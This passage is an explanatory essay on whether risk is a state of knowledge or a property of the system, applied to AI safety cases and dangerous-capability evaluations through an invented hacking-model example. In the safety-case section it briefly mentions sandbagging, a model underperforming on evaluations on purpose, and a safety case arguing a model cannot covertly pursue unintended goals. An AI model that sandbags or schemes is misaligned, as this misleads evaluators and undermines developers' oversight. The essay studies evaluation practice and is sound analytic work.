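# Is risk a state of knowledge or a property of the system? Two readings of risk in AI safety cases and dangerous-capability evaluations

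## What do safety cases and capability evaluations say about risk?

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Researchers call such a test a dangerous-capability evaluation. A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. When developers decide whether to release a model, they use both to judge whether its risk is low, acceptable or too high. Sometimes a later test of the same model contradicts that judgement. Whether the risk was there all along or rose when the developers learned the new result depends on what "risk" means, and the usual definitions leave that open.

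### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers have standard definitions of harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability that the harm occurs and its severity. For example, a loose roof tile is a hazard, and a passer-by's fractured skull is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the tile is to hit someone and how badly it would hurt them. The guide divides the probability further into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same tile poses almost no risk above a fenced-off yard, because people are rarely exposed to it there.

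AI safety researchers have adopted this vocabulary almost unchanged. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. In this vocabulary, a model that can hack is a hazard. The size of the risk it poses also depends on who can get access to it, what they would attack and how well the target's owners defend it. Even a perfect test of hacking ability would therefore measure only one of the factors that determine the risk.

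Neither definition specifies whether the probability is a state of knowledge or a property of the system, and the wording of the ISO/IEC guide supports both readings. The guide describes risk analysis as the use of available information to estimate the risk, which suggests a quantity that exists whether or not anyone estimates it correctly. But it also explains "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and whether a hazard is recognised depends on what people know. The difference may seldom matter for a helmet or a gas valve, because long accident records keep what engineers believe close to what happens, but a newly trained AI model has no such record.

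### From threat model to threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with an account of how harm could come about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the steps for cyberattacks, starting with a threat model (called a risk model in the paper) that names an attacker, a way of doing damage and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person wants to find and exploit weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The worry is that the model might provide "uplift", helping them work at the level of the next tier of attacker, who has one to three years of professional experience.

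Evaluators cannot test a model on a real power grid, so they choose proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises on which good performance correlates with the ability they care about. For hacking, these are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a "flag", usually a random string of characters. The solver either succeeds or fails, so a computer can mark the result. Goemans and colleagues use one set of challenges for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them.

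The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task. Tools might include a web browser or "scaffolding", software that lets a model act as an agent and work through a problem in many steps. All of these can change a score dramatically. Evaluators are standing in for the attacker, so how hard they should try depends on the threat model. A limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is a well-resourced state, they need the best methods known, and they should keep revising prompts, scaffolding and training data until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings little improvement. Even that may not be enough, because a state can hold private collections of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator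 has seen.

The evaluators compare the resulting score with a threshold. To set the threshold sensibly, they have to know how many of the challenges a non-expert with only an internet search would solve without the model, and how many an apprentice would. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers may not share a real attacker's motives. Evaluators can also ask experts for estimates.

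OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, even though no model had clearly crossed a threshold. They did so either because a model had met an early warning criterion or because they did not know enough to rule out that further testing would show it had crossed the threshold.

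### From a score to a claim about the world

A safety case has to explain why a score below the threshold means that the model is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that it must argue for an outcome, that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and not just list the tests the developer ran or the good practices it followed. They divide a safety case into its objectives (what has to be true for the system to be safe enough), the arguments that the objectives hold, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope (the conditions under which the case applies). The reader is meant to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give much the same definition from the perspective of safety engineering.

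Other industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to demonstrate that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that it followed design rules. After accidents in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, critics objected that companies could follow the rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as the alternative. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

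Safety cases can define "unacceptable" risk with a number or a phrase. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define it as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a figure for cyber risk. They argue that nobody can yet reliably check an AI system against such a number, and that tying evaluation scores to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends partly on the system's benefits.

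Their template sets out an inability argument: the system lacks the capability needed to cause the harm, even with no safeguards in place. (A developer could argue instead that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to use what it can do.) The template is a ladder of claims, each of which holds up the one above it. Slightly simplified, and following a single threat model down, it runs:

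1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. It poses no such risk through conventional cyberattacks, the kinds that experts already know.
3. It cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
4. It does not perform above the threshold on the discovery tasks or on the exploitation tasks.
5. In each form of test that the evaluators ran, it scored below the threshold.

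Evaluation results directly support only the lowest claim. Each higher claim needs a further assumption, which Goemans and colleagues state as a "side-claim". Scores show ability at the tasks only if the evaluators drew out as much capability as the threat model requires. Ability at the tasks shows ability to help with real attacks only if the tasks are good proxies and the threshold is in the right place. The next claim up requires that the developer has picked the right threat models. Goemans and colleagues ask for at least the "easiest" ones, which demand the least skill from the model, reasoning that a model that cannot help with an undemanding attack is unlikely to be a worry elsewhere. The top claim also has to cover novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance. The template relies on three measures for these: monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case when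 the threats change, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

A safety case should also record its defeaters, which are doubts or new facts that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument if left unanswered. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Outsiders who find a way to draw more capability from a model may keep it secret. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of it.

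The lowest level of the safety case no longer includes probability or severity, only a score. Goemans and colleagues define cyber risk as the "potential" of injury, damage or interference with rights as a result of a cyberattack, which is closer to what ISO/IEC calls a hazard than to what it calls a risk. They describe claims as statements about the state of the world, so the top claim appears to be true or false whatever the developer believes. Yet they also expect developers to hold such claims with varying levels of confidence, and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Those probabilities would express how confident the developer is in a claim, which is separate from any probability of harm that the claim might contain.

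Developers have begun to use the method on real models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI described safety cases in September 2026 as "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. The safety argument in that post relies more on containment, monitoring and the model's own alignment than on inability. Capability still matters, because OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do, and an evaluation that misses a capability would undermine that judgement too.

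None of this is settled practice. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. They admit that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are still out of reach, and the first open problem they list is how to specify the top-level claim.

### An invented case

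In an invented example, a developer gives a new model 20 hacking tasks. The model solves none of them, and the developer reports that the model poses low risk. Four months later, an outside team with better tools gets the model to solve 15 of the 20. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, have not changed.

In the template's chain of claims, the problem seems to lie near the bottom, in the assumption that the evaluators had elicited enough of the model's capability. Even that is not certain, because Goemans and colleagues count elicitation as inadequate when it falls short of what the attacker could do by "reasonably foreseeable" means. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the outside team's tools, the developer's elicitation was adequate by that definition, but the top claim may still be false. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues partly addresses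 this with a buffer for one year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting. Four months is well within that year, but whether the buffer covers a jump from 0 to 15 depends on how much improvement the developer had expected.

Did the risk rise during those four months? Since the weights stayed the same, it is natural to say that the risk was high from the start and the developer failed to see it. But the developer had tested the model, and someone who knew only the first result would have had little reason to call the risk high. The fault may instead be in the reporting, because the developer wrote "low risk" when the test showed only that the model solved 0 of 20 tasks with certain tools. Some answers also depend on whether the better tools already existed on the day of the first report, which the example doesn't specify.

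On the epistemic reading, risk expresses an assessor's uncertainty about harm given their evidence, so the risk that the developer assessed rose when the second result came in. On the objective reading, risk is a feature of the system in its setting, whatever anyone knows about it, so unless the setting had changed, the second test uncovered a risk that already existed when the developer wrote its report. On the two-level reading, harm has an objective chance, and an assessor holds credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) about the size of that chance, so the second result could shift the credences greatly without changing the chance.

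## What does it mean to treat risk as a state of knowledge?

On the epistemic reading, a developer that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a thousand is describing its own evidence, not a property of the model and its surroundings that a better test could measure. This idea of probability is older than modern risk analysis, and its bluntest advocate was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

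### Probability in the mind

In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" (transcribed by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*). He classed objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether and witches, which people had to stop believing in before they could think scientifically. He was still willing to calculate with probabilities. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) explains that he denied only that nature contains them in the way it contains masses and temperatures. For de Finetti, probabilities are degrees of belief, and the mathematics of probability keeps a person's beliefs consistent with each other.

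People can be uncertain in this sense about the future, a forgotten past, or something they could work out but haven't. De Finetti's example is the 2001st to 3000th digits of π. They are fixed, and anyone with a computer can find them, but someone who hasn't looked can still reasonably give each digit a one in ten chance of being a 5. Similarly, once a model is trained, it is more or less settled whether its weights can solve a hacking task with a given set of tools. A developer that hasn't tried those tools is still uncertain, and on de Finetti's view that uncertainty is enough to assign a probability.

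The British statistician Harold Jeffreys, who was also a Bayesian, seems to have disagreed. Nobody knew the 10,000th digit of *e*, he wrote, but the rules of mathematics already determine it, so the probability that it is a 5 is either zero or one. Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti and wonders why Jeffreys would take all of mathematics as given when asking about a digit, but not all of physics when asking about a coin toss. Jeffreys' rule would also be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer would learn that the probability was zero or one but not which.

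### Risk relative to the observer

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) based their definition of risk on this kind of probability, taking many of their examples from nuclear power. They say an analyst has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each set of answers is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* is the damage. The risk is the complete list of triplets. They dislike the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score.

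Kaplan and Garrick explain what *p* means with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and they call that confidence "probability 0.632". A person who gives a horse the same probability of winning tomorrow is exactly that confident, even though the race will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" only for the results of repeated trials, and later in the paper they assign probabilities to frequencies.

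It follows that risk depends on who is assessing it. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Kaplan and Garrick reject the phrase "perceived risk" for the man's answer because it suggests that there is also an absolute risk. They argue that whenever someone tries to specify the absolute risk, the result is somebody else's perceived risk.

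The invented case of the hacking model illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose that before any testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that attackers could get the model to do serious hacking. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a model with this ability would lead to a damaging attack on a water company within a year, and it ignores the risk from a model without it. The probability of harm is then 0.3 × 0.01, or 30 in 10,000.

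The model now solves 0 of the 20 tasks. The developer believes that if the ability were there, its tools would have revealed it 95 times in 100, and that a model without the ability would solve nothing. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(able, given 0 of 20) = (0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.02

The probability of harm falls to about 2 in 10,000. Four months later the outside team gets 15 of 20, the developer becomes practically certain that the model has the ability, and the probability rises to 100 in 10,000. On the epistemic reading, the risk itself rose about fiftyfold. Someone who insists that it was 100 all along is judging the earlier risk with later knowledge, like someone in Kaplan and Garrick's example who judges the risk of reaching into a mailbox after hearing about the snake inside.

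### Aven's five symbols

This makes the risk identical to the developer's list of probabilities, which is uncomfortable if the developer has been careless. Aven (2010), a risk analyst at the University of Stavanger in Norway, avoids this by separating risk from its description. He writes the risk as (A, C, U) and the description as (A, C, U, P, K). For the hacking model, the symbols stand for the following:

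| Symbol | Meaning | At the first report | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initiating event | A non-expert uses the model to break into a water company's network | The same |
| C | Consequences of A | Anything from a blocked intrusion to a city without clean water | The same |
| U | Uncertainty about whether A will occur and what C will be | Nobody knows if anyone will try, if the model can help or how far they would get | The model can help, but the rest is still unknown |
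| P | The assessor's probability | 2 in 10,000 over the next year | 100 in 10,000 over the next year |
| K | Background knowledge behind U and P | 0 of 20 solved; the assumption that the tools would reveal the ability 95 times in 100; guesses about attackers | 15 of 20 solved with the same weights; the same guesses about attackers |

P is still a degree of belief, which Aven explains by comparison with drawing a ball from an urn. In *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, he prefers this to the traditional comparison with betting, because what people will bet also depends on their attitude to money. But he thinks risk can exist without anyone assigning a probability, as it does when people drive a car. So the developer's "low risk" can be a poor description even though P has no true value. Aven doesn't fully accept the objective reading, though, and with Ortwin Renn he has criticised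 definitions that make risk a state of the world.

The description includes K because P alone can leave out a great deal. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gives a diver on offshore oil projects a 1% probability of health problems from diving over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested a higher figure, but many divers later suffered severe health problems. In another example, analysts put the probability of a leak on an oil installation at 10%, assuming that a new maintenance programme will stop critical equipment from deteriorating. The operations managers are worried about that deterioration, but the 10% does not reflect their worry. The figure of 2 in 10,000 rests on the same kind of assumption, that the tools would reveal the ability 95 times in 100, and it would not show whether another evaluator doubted this.

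A change in K can alter the estimate as much in a real assessment as in the invented one. Analysts assessed a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger before engineering studies had begun, and an engineering contractor assessed it again once the details were available. Aven reports that the second estimate of the frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people was 56 times the first.

Risk analysts call the quality of K the strength of knowledge. Aven would normally assess the weaknesses of K in words rather than put an error bar around P, because he argues that it makes no sense to be uncertain about one's own degree of belief. Two developers might both report a P of 2 in 10,000, one after three teams had spent weeks trying to make the model succeed and the other after an afternoon with a single prompt. The second developer's knowledge is much weaker, so a reader should expect its estimate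 to change more.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Wagenmakers, in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, quotes Laplace's observation that people often disagree about probabilities because they have different data. Calling risk a state of knowledge leaves open whose knowledge it is, which matters in a company, where the data is scattered across many people. In the invented case, the choice of whose knowledge to use can change the number as much as the second test did.

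Based only on the judgment of the analyst who ran the tasks, the probability of harm is 2 in 10,000. Suppose a panel then reviews the result, and one member has seen outsiders get far more out of earlier models. The panel decides that the developer's tools would have revealed the ability only half the time. By the same calculation, the chance that the model has the ability is then about 18%, and the probability of harm is 18 in 10,000. The panel ran no new tests, but it made the risk nine times higher by questioning an assumption. This illustrates why peer review is an essential part of the process, as George Apostolakis argues in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003).

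The relevant knowledge could also be everything the developer knows. Perhaps another team at the company had already got the model to solve several similar tasks while building a coding product, but never told the evaluators. Someone who knew both teams' results might be 90% sure that the model could hack, which would make the probability of harm 90 in 10,000. By this standard, the report of low risk was already wrong when the developer published it, even though the analyst who wrote it had reasoned well.

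The most demanding option is to count whatever a reasonable inquiry would have found. If the outside team's tools were freely available at the time of the first report, a reasonable inquiry would have included them, and the risk was 100 in 10,000 from the start. If nobody had built them yet, a reasonable inquiry might have reached only the panel's figure of 18. Goemans and colleagues' safety case template applies a similar standard to elicitation, based on what attackers could do by "reasonably foreseeable" means. Under this option, the risk may depend on knowledge that nobody had. It still differs from the objective reading because it excludes abilities that no reasonable inquiry could have uncovered.

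None of the founding texts settles whose knowledge counts. For a public report, the analyst's own knowledge seems too narrow, since readers rely on the developer and not on one employee. The developer should answer for at least everything it knows as an organization.

### Does anything go?

If probabilities exist only in the mind, a developer may seem free to choose whichever one it likes. *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who complained that Bayesian probabilities measure "merely psychological tendencies" and that theorems about such tendencies are useless to science.

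De Finetti requires only that a person's beliefs be coherent. A developer can't, for example, give its model a 2% chance of being able to hack and a 5% chance of causing an attack that requires hacking. But this requirement excludes very little. A developer would be coherent, though probably foolish, if it began by giving its model a one in a million chance of being able to hack and then updated correctly on 0 successes out of 20.

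Calibration is a tougher test. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If a developer is 98% sure of each of 50 negative results, outsiders who try hard to overturn them all should succeed about once. If they succeed ten times, the developer was overconfident. This check works for capability tests because outsiders can repeat them, but it can't work for disasters that have never happened.

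Kaplan had a more ambitious reply. He and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) calls this "evidence-based" probability and says that credibility is a property of the evidence, not the person. On this view, a developer's optimism would have no bearing on the correct probability.

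Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability, called a prior, and the evidence may not supply one. In the worked example, a developer that began 60% sure the model could hack, instead of 30%, would have been 7% sure after the clean test, instead of 2%. One traditional way to fix a prior is to give equal probabilities to symmetrical cases. De Finetti responded by asking which symmetry to use, and why anyone should be obliged to respect it. The prior soon stops mattering when there is plenty of data, but 20 tasks on a new model are too few for that.

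So the objection is partly right. Under the epistemic reading, reasonable assessors can disagree, and no formula will always settle who is correct. But they can publish K as well as P. If the developer has to write down that it started at 30% and trusted its tools 95 times in 100, outsiders can challenge those two numbers directly. That is much more useful than arguing about whether the risk is "low".

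### Does not testing keep the risk low?

The epistemic reading also seems to give developers a reason not to test their models. The man in Los Angeles saw no risk in his mailbox, and a developer that never tests its model for hacking ability will likewise never find out that the model can hack.

But a missing test is not evidence of safety. A developer that skips the 20 tasks keeps its prior, which in the worked example is 30 in 10,000, about fourteen times the figure after a clean test. The developer also shouldn't expect testing to raise the figure on average. It believes there is a 71.5% chance that the model solves nothing, which would lower the figure to 2, and a 28.5% chance that the model solves something, which would raise it to 100. The average weighted by those chances is 30, the same as the prior.

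The developer still has an incentive not to test. Suppose its policy is to release no model with a risk above 50 in 10,000. It can release the untested model, whose risk is 30 in 10,000. If it runs the test, it has a better than one in four chance of having to hold the model back. Skipping the test avoids that chance of a delay, though it doesn't lower the risk from the model.

The epistemic reading doesn't itself forbid this, so a regulator or reviewer would have to add a rule. The rule could require the developer to inquire, and hold it answerable for whatever a reasonable inquiry would have found. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues do when they ask readers of a safety case to presume that the system is unsafe. A developer that hasn't tested its model then can't make an inability argument.

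Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, which is another reason to look. A hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. This fits awkwardly with the rattlesnake example, since a driver who didn't know about the hole would report no risk. The comparison only works from the viewpoint of someone who knows about the hole and is watching both drivers. Still, the practical point is sound. A bad test result immediately raises the developer's estimate of the risk, but it also lets the developer restrict access or add safeguards, which can lower the estimate again.

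Priors help less with dangers that nobody has imagined, because a developer has no reason to think about their probability. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" row to the end of the list of scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in that row has happened so far. That is useful evidence for a type of power plant that has run for many years, but almost useless for a model released last week.

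### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

Even a developer that reasons honestly may produce an estimate that nobody else should act on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they are concerned that governments use these estimates to justify restrictions, such as limits on openly released models, and owe an explanation to the people those restrictions burden.

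Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but AI has no equivalent theory. Forecasters of AI extinction are left with their own judgement, and they disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

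Track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never reports less than 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously. Yet being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

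Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted the conclusion, because they thought that someone without enough data has no alternative to using probability. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to their own quite confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. But their argument about justification is still strong, and it applies to the 1 in 100 in the worked example, which no accident record or theory supports. The argument is much weaker against forecasts about the tests themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, including benchmark scores, because forecasters can build up a record on them. The question "Will an outside team solve any of these 20 tasks within six months?" is of that kind.

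If one number doesn't show how little anyone knows, another option is to report more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends two further measures called Belief and Plausibility. In Lohn's example, only three of a die's six sides are visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and it closes as someone reveals the hidden sides.

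For AI risks, an expert would divide their confidence into certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which together add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C ÷ (C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with I = 0.996. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, and a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which case the expert means.

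The same split can be applied to a negative test result. After a result of 0 of 20, a developer with modest confidence in its tools might assign 0 to evidence that the model can hack, 0.4 to evidence that it can't, and 0.6 to ignorance. Lohn's formula then gives a probability of zero, but the Plausibility is 0.6. "Low risk" fairly summarizes the probability but badly misrepresents the Plausibility. To reveal this difference, Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

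His measures have problems of their own, most of which he admits. Experts still have to put numbers on things they don't know, and they have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. The rules for combining experts' judgments can also give very different results. Suppose one expert assigns 15% of their belief to a catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe. One rule gives a combined Plausibility of 0.042 and another gives 0.32. Kaplan had looked at the underlying mathematics, Dempster–Shafer theory, in 1997 and thought that it fixed "alleged deficiencies" that probability didn't have.

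The brief also does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who asked for a justification and not only a fuller account of the uncertainty. Lohn expects ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large Plausibilities, which could lead governments to act more aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, so a high Plausibility with very little Belief would presumably not persuade them.

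## What does it mean to treat risk as a property of the system?

On the objective reading, a model's risk has some size whether or not the developer's evidence reveals it, so the developer can be wrong about it, as a doctor can be wrong about a patient's blood pressure. People often talk about risk this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson describes someone who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain whether it could poison her, but there is no risk that it will, because grass snakes have no poison. Hansson suggests that the difference between risk and uncertainty is partly like the difference between truth and belief.

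Kaplan and Garrick's man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox is in the opposite position, because he feels no uncertainty but is in danger. If the snake had crawled in by itself and nobody knew, most people would still say that the man risked a bite when he reached inside. Kaplan and Garrick could answer that this is the judgment of the storyteller, who knows about the snake, but that seems a roundabout way to explain why the man was in danger.

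Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter, though. If the woman had picked up the grass snake before finding out what it was, a friend could reasonably tell her she had taken a risk. Anyone who thinks risk is in the world still has to explain what kind of thing it is. Philosophers and risk researchers have given several answers, which lead to different verdicts on the hacking model.

### Frequencies and tendencies

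Hansson writes that risk researchers use "objective risk" to mean the frequency of harm in a long series of similar cases. This works well for a type of machine part with a long service record. Engineers can count how many have failed, and the failure rate would be the same if they had never counted.

The hacking tasks suit this approach too, because evaluators can repeat them. The model solves almost none with the developer's tools and about three-quarters with the outside team's. Both frequencies were true of the same weights on the day of the first report, although nobody could have measured the higher one if the outside team's tools did not exist yet.

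The frequency of harm is harder to define, because the developer releases this model only once. A frequentist has to imagine many years in which similar attackers have access to a similar model, and ask in what fraction of those years someone seriously damages a water company. In the worked example, which uses made-up numbers, the developer put this fraction at 1 in 100 for a model that can hack. If that was correct, the risk was already 100 in 10,000 on the day of the first report, and the estimate of 2 in 10,000 was about fifty times too low, however carefully the developer had reasoned.

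But the model belongs to many series at once, and the frequency of harm differs between them. Suppose the percentages in the worked example were all accurate counts from a large population of models:

| Series of models | Damaging attacks per 10,000 models per year |
|---|---|
| New models that nobody has tested for hacking | 30 |
| Models that solve 0 of 20 tasks with the developer's tools | 2 |
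| Models that can hack, given good enough tools | 100 |

These are real frequencies, and none of them depends on anyone's opinion. They are the same figures that the developer reached before its test, after its test, and after the outside team's result. A frequentist has to choose one row as the risk of this model, and philosophers call the problem of how to choose it the reference class problem. Choosing the row according to what people know about the model would make risk depend on knowledge again, as it does in the epistemic reading.

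A realist, someone who thinks risk exists independently of what anyone knows, can reply that the series should depend only on whatever makes an attack more or less likely, such as the weights, the attackers and the water company's defences. A test score in a report neither helps nor hinders an attacker, so the row with a frequency of 2 drops out. This is a good reply, but the list of causes is very long. Attackers differ in skill, and water companies differ in how quickly they fix their software. Each detail shortens the series, until it contains only one model in one year and the frequency must be either zero or one.

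Some philosophers respond by defining probability without the series. In the 1950s Karl Popper proposed that a probability can be a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. A loaded die has a tendency to land on six even if someone throws it once and then melts it down. Long-run frequencies are evidence of the tendency but don't make it up. The tendency belongs to the whole set-up, including how the person throws the die, and not to the die alone. On this view, the model, its users, its safeguards and its potential targets together had some tendency to produce an attack on the day of the first report, and the outside team later learned something about that tendency.

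Propensities can apply to a single release, but it is hard to say what they are apart from the frequencies they are supposed to explain. Harold Jeffreys' point about the digits of *e* also applies to them. If attackers' decisions and the model's outputs all follow from earlier causes, the tendency to produce an attack this year is already zero or one, and the figure of 1 in 100 only measures ignorance. A defender can reply that the tendency belongs to a type of set-up, described in about as much detail as an engineer would use. But then somebody has to decide how much detail that is, which is the reference class problem again.

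There are still facts about risk to discover. Hansson points out that the climate is a single complex system and nobody can predict important aspects of it, yet there is no reasonable doubt that people are changing it or about the general kind of risks this creates. Similarly, a developer might know that releasing a capable hacking model makes attacks more likely, even if no exact figure of 100 in 10,000 exists.

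### Risk as a state of the world

The American sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. His definition leaves out probability. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, Rosa (1998) tried to get past a long dispute between realists and social constructivists. He combined realism about risks themselves with what he called "epistemological hierarchicalism", roughly the view that some claims to know about a risk are better than others.

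In the hacking model's case, people's drinking water was at stake and the outcome was uncertain, both at the first report and four months later. By Rosa's definition, there was a risk on both dates, but the definition gives no way to tell whether that risk was low.

In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) mainly object that if risk is a state of the world, nobody can conclude that it is high or low, or compare the risks of different options. They propose that "risk" refer instead to uncertainty about an activity's consequences and to the severity of those consequences. The objection matters for AI developers because they have to judge whether a model's risk is low and compare the risks of different ways to release it. Publishing the weights and offering the model through a monitored interface both put the water supply at stake with an uncertain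 outcome, and a developer needs to know which is worse.

Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, replied that it is contradictory to combine what risk is and what people know about it in one definition. Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, agreed that separating the two is attractive but argued that Rosa's way of doing so causes conceptual difficulties that theirs avoids. The three later wrote *On the ontological status of the concept of risk* (2011) together.

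A realist could add that states of the world often vary in degree. A flood, for example, can be one metre deep or five. Rosa's definition lacks such a scale, and the obvious one to add is the chance of harm together with its severity. Using that scale means returning to frequencies or propensities and their problems. So Aven and Renn have shown that the definition is incomplete, but not that risk is in the mind.

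The word "uncertain" may be a bigger problem for Rosa. If it means that somebody is uncertain, then risk as he defines it depends on knowledge, and an observer who knew everything would find no risks. Aven has argued that uncertainty about the future can be objective in a weak sense, because everyone agrees that nobody can foresee it accurately. This seems right for next year's cyberattacks. It is less convincing for whether the weights can solve the hacking tasks, because the answer was already settled, and one team could have known it while another did not.

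### How easily the harm could happen

Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, argues that accounts based on probability leave out a kind of risk. On his "modal" account, the risk of an event depends on how much would have to change for it to happen. Philosophers express this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. An event is risky if it happens in a close world, meaning one very similar to the actual world. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a worn-out car, which could easily break down because only one part that is already close to failing has to give way.

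The standard illustration is a bomb that will explode if one particular set of lottery numbers comes up tonight. The odds against this are millions to one, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to happen. Many people find this bomb riskier than one that needs an equally improbable series of bizarre events to set it off.

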